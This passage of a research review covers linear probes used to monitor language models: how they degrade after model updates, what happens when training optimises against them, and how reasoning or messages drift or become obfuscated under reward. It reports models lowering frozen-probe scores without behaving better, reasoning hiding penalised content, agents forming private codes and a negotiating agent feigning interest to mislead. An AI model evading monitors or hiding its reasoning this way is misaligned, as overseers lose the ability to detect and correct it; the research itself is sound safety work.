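How much a probe's performance fell depended as much on the property it detected as on the update. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate requests a model should refuse from harmless requests that look similar. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the privacy probes use.

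The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement with Tsatsos, who picked the layer where the classes separated best. Duan tested six fixed layers, requiring only that the probe's initial AUROC be at least 0.75. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes that detect harmful prompts on public model updates. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 at the best layer but fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers.

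When Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cases, they regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still there, but in a form that the old probes could not classify as accurately. An old probe can also be repaired without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a matrix A that maps each new activation x onto the corresponding old one, and applying the probe to Ax. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan used a lenient standard, counting a case as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

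*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) changes the probe's input instead, describing each example by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of "anchor" examples. These angles stay the same if fine-tuning rotates all the activations together. Probes trained on the angles held up better after model updates than ordinary probes did, and many also worked on independently trained models. But on one set of trivia questions, the average AUROC was 0.89 on the model a probe was trained on and 0.73 on another model. The new model can therefore hold the information in an arrangement that the old probe can't use.

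### Fine-tuning that changes what the model treats as true

In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts. They then applied the same frozen probe to many versions of Qwen3-14B, each fine-tuned on invented documents meant to give it one of four unusual behaviours, such as excessive optimism.

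With no system prompt, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.978 to an average of 0.899 after fine-tuning, and to 0.835 for the optimism model. It fell only to 0.949 with grafting, which trains the weight changes on the original pretrained model and then adds them to the chat model.

A second test measured how well the probe could separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after direct fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model's own answers had changed too. It gave Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. Some of the drop in AUROC may therefore come from the probe correctly reading a network that now represents fictional things as real. An AUROC calculated from fixed labels can't distinguish this from the probe becoming inaccurate.

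Reinforcement learning can also make a probe out of date. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used a probe to read which task a prompt had assigned to a given name. While a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a coding reward, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe retrained at each stage fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half the loss. This result comes from a single training run, and some of the data and code are not public.

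### Behaviour can change long before representations do

A model may stop doing something while its activations still represent it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but they could still interpret them in a prompt, and their activations represented deleted and retained versions of the same symbol similarly. Their ability to interpret the deleted rules faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

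The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. After t updates, a consistent push moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt, while random fluctuations partly cancel and move them a distance roughly proportional to η√t. The number of updates needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for the push and 1/η² for the fluctuations. In the experiments, tripling the learning rate made the behaviour disappear about three times as fast, as predicted for a push, and the representations about nine times as fast, as predicted for fluctuations.

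Random drift can damage a representation even when nothing in the training objective favors removing it. Penalizing movement away from the starting weights slowed or prevented this damage. In a separate test, a model was trained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French long before the 100th fine-tuning update, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only later.

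For monitoring, this means that information a probe could detect may remain long after the matching behaviour has gone, but an old probe may not be able to detect it. Luo and colleagues compared activations within each version of the model and trained new linear probes each time. A rotation of the whole representation could leave both measures high and still make an old probe inaccurate.

### A good ranking with a broken alarm

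AUROC measures only the order of the scores. If fine-tuning adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, but more examples cross a fixed threshold. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts.

| Change in every score | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
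|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

Shire and Kim found both kinds of failure in real models. They set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate, froze them, and replaced the model. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with the instruction-tuned chat version, false alarms rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, although AUROC only fell from 0.917 to 0.911. A later update of the chat model had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. The second failure is harder to notice because users complain about false alarms but not about harmful prompts that were missed.

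False alarms at least doubled in eight of nine tests on updates that started from base models. In nine other tests, mostly on models that were already instruction-tuned, they doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference. None of the 18 tests met Duan's criteria for a failed probe.

The training data can matter more than the amount of training. After 25 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with a safety dataset.

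Comparing the old and new activations doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, yet false alarms tripled. Duan's type of repair doesn't solve the problem either. When Shire and Kim mapped new activations back onto old ones, the ranking stayed good, but with one way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test.

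A simpler repair is to score stored harmless prompts with the updated model and move the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. In the nine tests that started from base models, this brought false alarms to within about 2% of the target rate. It can't restore lost detection, though. For the Mistral chat model, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

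### What to check before reusing a probe

A user who keeps the probe's original test data can run most of these checks without collecting new labels:

1. **Count the false alarms.** Run stored harmless prompts through the new model, in the format it will receive in use, and count how many exceed the old threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about 10 should do so, and chance alone could easily give anything from 4 to 16. A count of 30 means that the threshold has failed.
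2. **Reset the threshold on suitable prompts.** The stored prompts need to resemble current use. When Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.
3. **Measure detection at the new threshold.** This requires labelled harmful examples, because harmless prompts reveal nothing about missed cases.
4. **Train a second probe on the new model.** If it does much better than the old one on the same examples, the old probe is out of date. If both do badly, the property may have become harder to read, or the network may now represent it differently.
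5. **Compare the probe with a text-only classifier.** Use prompts from a source that neither was trained on, including harmless ones that sound alarming, since a probe that mostly detects alarming words can pass the other four checks.

A team with many probes can first recheck the ones most likely to fail. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. Rechecking the 30% of probes it ranked most likely to fail found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than choosing the same number by simpler methods.

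## What happens when the probe guides the training?

Training a model on a probe's score can improve the model's behaviour, or it can lower the score and leave the behaviour almost unchanged. The outcome depends largely on whether training can change the activations that the probe reads. If it can, a frozen probe may soon stop providing a useful training signal, while a probe refitted after every update can keep working. A frozen probe can also keep working if it reads a separate, frozen copy of the network.

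### Training directly through the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments on three language models. Two complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. The third, Qwen3-14B, often gave dishonest answers under pressure.

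For harmfulness, the researchers fitted the first probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses from an existing dataset. At each training step, the model wrote responses to eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the probe scored the activations h at every token (a word or part of a word). A positive score, z(h), meant "harmful". The model then trained to minimise

L_probe + β · L_KL, where L_probe = the average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h))

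A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, and a token that scores −1 or less adds nothing. If there are several probes, their losses are added together. The second term, L_KL, is a KL penalty on a fixed pool of ordinary requests. It doesn't cover harmful requests, so the answers to those can change freely. The objective includes no examples of good refusals.

The gradient passes through the probe into the network. For a linear probe, the gradient of the score with respect to the activations is the probe's weight vector, w. The most direct way to reduce the loss is therefore to push every activation in the direction −w, regardless of the response's content.

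### A shift across a fixed boundary

Suppose harmful responses score +2 on average and harmless ones −2, and the alarm goes off for any score above 0. Training then lowers every score by 3.

| | Average harmful score | Average harmless score | Gap | Probe loss at the harmful average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +2 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| After the shift, frozen probe | −1 | −5 | 4 | 0 |
| After the shift, refitted probe | +2 | −2 | 4 | 3 |

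With the frozen probe, the alarm stops and the loss disappears, even though the model's representations of the two kinds of response are as far apart as before. The AUROC doesn't change, as with uniform shifts after ordinary fine-tuning. Refitting the probe moves its boundary to the new midpoint, at −3 on the old scale, and the alarm works again.

The frozen probes failed in this way. In Llama, harmful and harmless activations moved together in the direction −w over the first few steps, until the harmful ones crossed the boundary. The probe loss fell to zero, but on 100 harmful requests the models still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much a response helps with a harmful request. New linear probes fitted afterward had AUROCs of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, at least as high as before training.

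### Refitting the probe after each update

In another version of the experiment, the researchers ran the original labelled responses through the current model after each update and continued training the probe on the new activations. This is alternating training. As with Cooper's answer checker, the labels came from a source that the model couldn't affect. Shifting all the activations no longer gives the model a lasting gain, because the retrained probe adjusts its boundary to match. The model can keep the loss low by writing responses whose activations resemble those of harmless text. It could also make harmful and harmless text indistinguishable to the probe, which would make the probe useless for monitoring.

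The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests from a separate test set. The researchers used either one linear probe or a set of 16 nonlinear probes, any of which could trigger a detection.

| Probe during training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
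| Refitted from its current weights | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained from scratch each time | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Both ways of updating the probe worked far better than freezing it. The smaller differences are less certain, because a second set of scores for the same trained models gave different results. For Llama, the first set gave 0.22 with both one refitted probe and 16 retrained probes, while the second gave 0.35 and 0.38. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an earlier conference abstract on closely matching experiments, reports the same contrast between frozen and updated probes.

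Honesty also improved on the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to plain questions. For example, Qwen3-14B's plain answer was that *Tyrannosaurus rex* existed, but when a user demanded an article proving the opposite, its response included made-up whistleblowers and suppressed records. After training with refitted probes, its response challenged the premise. The share of questions without a contradiction between the two answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same 100 questions to choose the best version of each model.

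Performance fell only slightly, partly because the researchers considered only versions that kept at least 95% of the starting model's utility. They measured utility as the average score on tests of general knowledge, maths and following instructions. With one refitted probe, Mistral's score fell from 0.56 to 0.53 on knowledge and from 0.45 to 0.39 on instructions, but rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on maths. The maths and instruction tests had only 100 questions each, so changes of a few points may be noise.

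For comparison, the experiments also included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. On Mistral, DPO lowered harmfulness to 0.15 with 750 pairs and 0.11 with 5,000. It did much worse on Llama, where the scores were 0.52 and 0.59. Probe training gave a better trade-off between safety and utility on Mistral when data were limited, but with 5,000 pairs the two methods were about equal.

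### What the models wrote instead of refusing

A lower harmfulness score didn't always mean a better response. The selected models trained with refitted probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Often they redirected the request. For example, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama described a "bomb dish" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. In other cases, they appeared to comply but left out anything usable.

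Much of the remaining output was broken text, especially from Mistral. When asked for a way to post fake customer reviews, one model introduced a strategy and then counted upwards. Such a response satisfies the probe because it isn't harmful, and the objective has no other requirement for answers to harmful requests. Qwen's answers stayed coherent in the honesty experiments, so this kind of training doesn't always produce broken text. The models fully or partly refused at most 6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

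The new behaviour was fragile. After further training on just 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of the Llama model trained with 16 refitted probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The score of the original Llama, which had ordinary safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest that later training may override the small set of weight changes the probes had produced, but they didn't test this.

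### Could a new probe still find the property?

Training with refitted probes did not hide harmfulness or dishonesty from new probes. Linear probes fitted from scratch after training had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before. This held even after training against nonlinear probes, so detecting either property still did not require a more complex probe.

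The result is reassuring but narrow. The main test used labelled responses that the trained models hadn't written, from the same dataset as the probes' training examples. It therefore shows that the models still represent harmfulness in text they didn't write, but not whether a probe would catch their own remaining bad answers, which is harder to establish. On the MASK questions, where honesty had improved, a new probe's AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

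In one of the harmless "bomb" recipes, a new probe also gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could equally mean that the probe responds to alarming words, as some of Tsatsos's probes did.

How researchers update the probe may also matter. The earlier abstract reports that new probes could separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer. In the fuller results, however, some later layers became harder to monitor when the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at each step. This problem could grow in a much longer run.

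### Reading a frozen copy of the model

Frozen probes worked much better for Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter language model, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. A stronger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had labelled examples for four probes. The pipeline works as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false.
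2. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage to do so.
3. A frozen copy of the original model processes the passage. A third probe reads the copy's activations to grade retractions, and a fourth grades corrections.
4. The reward is the probe's grade multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original model assigns from the text.
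5. The policy trains on this reward by reinforcement learning, for 360 steps in total.

This setup freezes the probes' weights and all the layers beneath them. The policy can therefore change its score only by changing its text, as with a frozen reward model.

The reward probes had an AUROC of 0.88 on test data. They also ranked the model's corrections better than the model did. When Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 interventions for each false claim, choosing by probe score gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by the model's own grades. Grading a passage with Gemini and web search cost about 90 times as much as grading it with the probes.

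### Where the 58% reduction came from

The whole system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of this came from detecting and correcting errors while the model was answering. The fall has three parts:

- **10 points from the policy itself.** After training, the model made fewer false claims even with no probes running.
- **35 points from context.** Once a correction appeared in an answer, the rest of the answer contained fewer errors.
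- **13 points from the corrections themselves.** These removed or fixed particular false claims.

Without any reinforcement learning, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31%, over half of the headline figure, when it used the same probes and had corrections inserted into its answers. The full system also wrote up to 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose one, which helped slightly.

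The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so the 10-point improvement didn't come from saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little. The largest change was a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 72.3% to 73.0%. However, Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the final evaluation, so any error it made consistently could have affected both. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand to reduce this risk.

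Goodfire then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy. In a single training run, it chose the best of 32 corrections using activations from either the policy or the original model, and the success rates were essentially the same. The company's summary of the study, *Features as Rewards*, calls this "only a first data point".

The test would also have missed a shift in all the scores, the failure that made the alarm useless in the other study. Choosing the best of 32 depends only on the order of their scores, so lowering every score by 3 would leave the choice unchanged. The probe that flags false claims has a fixed threshold, so it gives better evidence against a large shift. On the trained policy's activations, 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. But that probe's score was never part of the reward, so training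 put less pressure on it.

### Why one frozen probe failed and another worked

Three differences between the studies could explain the results, and the experiments don't fully separate them.

In the harmfulness experiments, the frozen probe read activations from the network being trained, so a shift in the policy's activations could improve the probe's score. In the hallucination experiment, the probe read a network that wasn't changing, so a shift in the policy's activations had no effect on the score.

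**Whether gradients reach the activations.** When a score is part of the loss, its gradient shows how to change each activation. In reinforcement learning, the basic update is

(reward − average reward) × ∇ log π(text)

Here ∇ log π(text) is the change in the weights that makes the text more likely. The reward only sets how strongly to reinforce the text, so the update does not directly push activations across the probe's boundary. Goodfire credits the frozen copy with keeping gradients away from the probes, but with this kind of update, the score would be only a number even if the probe read the policy's own activations. The policy could then still learn to produce texts whose activations happened to score low. Neither study tested this intermediate case, so the benefit of the frozen copy has not been measured.

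Goodfire also concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't establish this, because changing the policy's representations earned no reward.

The harmfulness runs lasted 50 steps and the hallucination run lasted 360, so duration alone can't explain why the probes failed in the shorter runs. Steps are a poor measure of optimization pressure, because a gradient through the probe gives a direction for every token, while a reward gives a single number for a whole passage. Prasad and colleagues accept that a policy might learn to evade even their probes with further training.

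The rewards also differed in a way that probably affected the text. When the reward is multiplied by legibility and relevance, an unreadable passage gets almost no reward, however well it scores on the probe. The harmfulness objective had no such factor for answers to harmful requests, and it produced a lot of broken text.

### Held-out, combined and retrained probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared training on a probe's gradient directly with training on a less direct signal from the probe. They used one small model, Gemma-3-1B, which has 1 billion parameters. In the direct version, the model trained to reproduce toxic online comments, with a penalty equal to a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity. In the other version, the original model wrote five responses to each prompt, the probe used that model's activations to pick the most and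 least toxic ones, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. This version resembles the frozen copy because the probe scored every response before any weights changed.

They then measured AUROC for the probes used in training, for held-out probes fitted to other examples, and for new probes fitted after training.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
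|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses to about 22% of the prompts. DPO reduced this substantially, while the direct penalty barely offset the effect of the toxic comments. The penalty also slightly lowered the training probes' AUROC, but a new probe regained the lost AUROC. Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty mainly pushed all the scores down without changing their order, as in the example above.

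Using ten probes instead of one didn't reduce toxicity further. It was associated with higher AUROCs after DPO but made little difference to them after the penalty. Wehner and Fritz conclude that an ensemble is largely unnecessary if developers can retrain a probe afterwards. DPO with a text classifier, which used no probe, produced the lowest AUROCs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing responses by probe score encourages the model to preserve the distinction that the probe detects. This is plausible, but the study can't settle the question because it ran each method only once, its results were noisy, and it based toxicity rates on only 100 prompts.

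In the harmfulness experiments, the refitted probes' weights rotated by up to 90° during training. This doesn't prove that the network's representation rotated as far, because very different directions can detect the same property. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes came from the same network and the same kind of data, yet their average cosine similarity was only 0.25, equivalent to an angle of about 75°.

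Other research has found that training on feedback from detectors can teach models to avoid detection instead of behaving better, depending on the detector and the training method.

### A stable score can still be the wrong target

A score can be a poor target to maximise even when the activations it is based on are protected. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, tested this in Octo-Base, a model that controls simulated robots. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the model's activations and found some that were associated with success. Then, without training the model, they generated several possible action sequences and chose the one whose features gave the highest reward.

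This raised the feature reward far above that of randomly chosen actions, but the robot completed only one of four tasks. It completed all four under the model's normal control, three with the researchers' own sampling procedure, and one with randomly chosen actions. Four tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, but the weights never changed, so altered representations can't explain the failures. Although the features were associated with success, raising the feature reward did not reliably produce it.

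### Should interpretability tools guide training at all?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Developers need these tools to detect when a model misbehaves. Mowshowitz argues that training on the tools' results means "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking", so the tools will fail when developers most need them. On this view, developers should train only on a model's final output and save the tools for checking the model.

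Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees about the straightforward use of these tools on language models, but defends a different design. He starts from human compassion. Believing that a distant friend is suffering can feel bad, so the brain's reward must respond to what a person believes. He argues that this can work because beliefs and desires are trained separately. Prediction trains the beliefs, and reward changes only the desires, so reward doesn't directly rewrite the beliefs that produced it.

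A probe on a frozen copy satisfies a stricter version of this condition, because nothing in training changes the activations it reads. But Byrnes later amended his argument, noting that reward can strengthen a deceptive plan that already exists and avoids the alarm, even though no gradient created it. In the hallucination experiment, reward would likewise strengthen a false correction that the probe happened to score as correct.

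*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its results as evidence against a blanket ban on training against probes, and supports the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's call for more experiments on the benefits and risks. There is a good case for such experiments, because every training signal is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and the harm Mowshowitz predicts can be measured. In the paper's experiments, new probes could still find the properties after training.

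The ban makes most sense for misbehaviour that nobody knows how to label. Refitting a probe and checking afterwards with a new one both require examples of the property. Researchers trained the dishonesty probes on models instructed to deceive, so the labels were easy to obtain. Developers would have no such examples of a kind of deception they haven't yet recognised, and the only useful warning might come from a tool they had kept out of training.

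## Does text passed between components keep its ordinary meaning?

Text passed between components often loses its ordinary meaning when training rewards only the final result. It can turn into a private code between two components, or stay fluent while its claims become false. Freezing the component that writes the text keeps its language stable but limits task performance. In translation experiments, rewards or training steps that protected the language did better than freezing and lost little or none of the original English.

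### Agents that drift away from English

When agents that have learned a human language are then trained to succeed at a task, their use of the language can change, which is called language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) lists three forms. Grammar can erode, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Words can change meaning, as when "an old teaching" stands for an old man. An agent's words can also stop matching its actions, as when it agrees to one trade and carries out another.

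In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, and the two had to agree on a split by exchanging messages. They first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then trained one copy by reinforcement learning and kept its partner frozen, because updating both had led the agents away from human language. After every four reward updates, they made one update on the human dialogues.

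The language stayed fairly close to the original. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts what people wrote, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. The agent's average score against its frozen partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but against people it fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The agent seems to have learned, in part, how to beat one particular partner. Some of its messages were misleading despite their human-like wording. In some dialogues, the agent showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later conceded the item as a supposed compromise.

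Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game that measures drift directly. One agent translates a French image caption into English, and another translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German. The researchers used correct English captions only to check the intermediate English. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

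| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| French–English agent frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents trained, German reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both trained, with a reward for plausible English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both trained, with rewards for plausible English and for matching the image | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training both agents freely improved the German by 2 points more than freezing did, but the English score fell by more than half. In one trained pair, "punk" came to mean "child". The French–English agent used "punk" in 15 of 35 captions whose correct English contained "child", and the other agent could still produce the right German. No training data linked the two words, so the agents must have developed this usage during the game.

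The reward for plausible English came from a separate language model, which scored how likely each message was. This restored much of the grammar but didn't check the meaning, since a sentence can be perfect English and describe the wrong scene. The image reward partly checked the meaning by scoring how well a message picked out the photograph that the caption described. With both rewards, the agents produced better German than either the frozen or the unconstrained pair. Keeping the messages close to ordinary English therefore didn't make the translations worse here, perhaps because the second agent could already process ordinary English.

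### Alternating between the task and imitation

Seeded iterated learning, the method that Lu and colleagues tested on the same game, is a form of alternating training:

1. Copy the current pair of agents, the "students", to make "teachers".
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a short time.
3. Have the French–English teacher translate many captions, and train its student to imitate the translations for a limited number of steps.
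4. Freeze that student while the English–German student adapts to its messages, then repeat.

Because the time for imitation is limited, a student learns regular patterns, which it picks up quickly, but not odd usages, which it would have to memorise. In most rounds, the student's English was more plausible than its teacher's.

Lu and colleagues found that freezing the French–English agent raised the German score by 5.3 points. Unrestricted training raised it by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English score. When they stopped seeded iterated learning partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English soon began to deteriorate.

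They also tried mixing human translations into joint training. With a low weight on the human text, the English drifted. Higher weights stopped the drift but left the German score 0.9 to 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning. A follow-up by Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, found that training with human text could collapse late in a run, while seeded iterated learning made models worse at predicting human text. Combining the two methods reduced both problems.

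### Reasoning before an answer

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers also passes text from one step to the next. The reasoning is the intermediate text, and the same weights usually write both parts. If the reward depends only on the answer, the model maximises its chance of answering correctly:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, z is the reasoning, y is the correct answer, and the sum is over every possible z. If ordinary reasoning and garbled reasoning both lead to the correct answer 80% of the time, they receive the same reward.

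Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that reward training sets no upper limit on language drift, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed collection of texts does. They tested this on grade-school maths with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Other models received the start of each piece of reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it led to. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation training, but there was almost no difference for Qwen.

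Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to discover new behaviour. Separate reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's reasoning than imitation-trained runs were, which suggests that each run's reasoning drifted in a different way.

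The paper also proves that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and concludes that frontier models may not be able to keep their reasoning readable without losing performance. The theorem is weaker than this conclusion because its measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model can drift while its reasoning stays exactly as a person would write it. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. If a model with human reasoning cuts its error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million, its measured drift rises from 0.37 to 1.06, although its reasoning is no harder to read.

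However, Sullivan and Koller cite some practical evidence that making reasoning more readable can reduce performance. DeepSeek-R1 lost some performance when its developers penalised it for mixing languages in its reasoning.

Readable reasoning may still have little effect on the answer. The 2026 study *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* concludes that rewarding answers alone doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning or that a reader can verify the reasoning.

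### Scoring the output can change the reasoning

Developers who want to monitor reasoning could leave it out of the score and penalise bad behaviour only in the final output. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that this can still make the reasoning less informative. Let T be the reward for completing the task and P the penalty on the output. The basic update is then

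(T − P) × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z)]

The ∇ log π(y | x, z) term trains the model to avoid penalised content in its output. Because the same weights produce the reasoning, the model can learn to avoid that content there too. The ∇ log π(z | x) term changes the reasoning directly by making reasoning that tends to come before an acceptable output more likely.

Each route has its own remedy. Developers can use one model for the reasoning and another for the output, which removes the shared weights. They can also direct each reward to the part it concerns, so that the penalty trains only the output. With both remedies, the update becomes

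T × ∇ log π₁(z | x) + (T − P) × ∇ log π₂(y | x, z)

where π₁ writes the reasoning and π₂ writes the output. The output model still learns from the penalty, while the reasoning model learns only from success at the task.

Drori and colleagues tested the remedies in three settings and averaged ten runs for each result. In every setting, they also ran the output check on the reasoning, but never used the result of checking the reasoning in training.

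| Setting | What the output check looked for | Effect of the penalty on reasoning | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a task in a computer terminal | Mentions of the program that checks answers | Fewer mentions | Mentions fully restored, reward still high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | The derivative written out in full | The full derivative disappeared | Mostly restored, with the same reward |
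| Answering questions that come with a hint | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions | Mentions about as common as without a penalty, but reward close to zero |

In the hint setting, each remedy on its own also kept the reasoning informative but lowered the reward. The conference abstract describes the remedies as improving the balance between monitoring and task performance, which is true of only two of the three settings. The models also didn't need to write down the affected content. These results are compatible with earlier work, which found that reasoning stays informative when a model can't solve the task without it.

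### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate the two jobs further and train them in sequence. They first train a "solver" to get maths problems right, then freeze it and train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller model, the verifier, can check them. The translator must keep the solver's final answer. In a second role, it is trained to make wrong answers convincing, which gives the verifier practice at rejecting them.

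The solver was 57.0% accurate on new problems, and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate. A single model trained for both correctness and checkability reached only 22.3%. Staged training therefore avoided a large loss of accuracy, the opposite of the usual pattern with concept layers. Part of the gap may exist because the single model could not reason before writing its solution.

The translated text may not describe how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer, so a translator could replace a muddled argument with a clean one and still count as faithful. This standard is enough for a user who wants to check the answer, but not for one who wants to know why the solver gave it. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

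### Putting a model's activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use text to describe what a network represents internally. The work comes from the AI company Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h from a frozen target model into a short text z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. The two train jointly to minimise the average of

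‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The researchers report success as the share of variance explained, where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. Freezing the target model keeps the activations stable, but it doesn't keep the meaning of the words stable. Nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or true.

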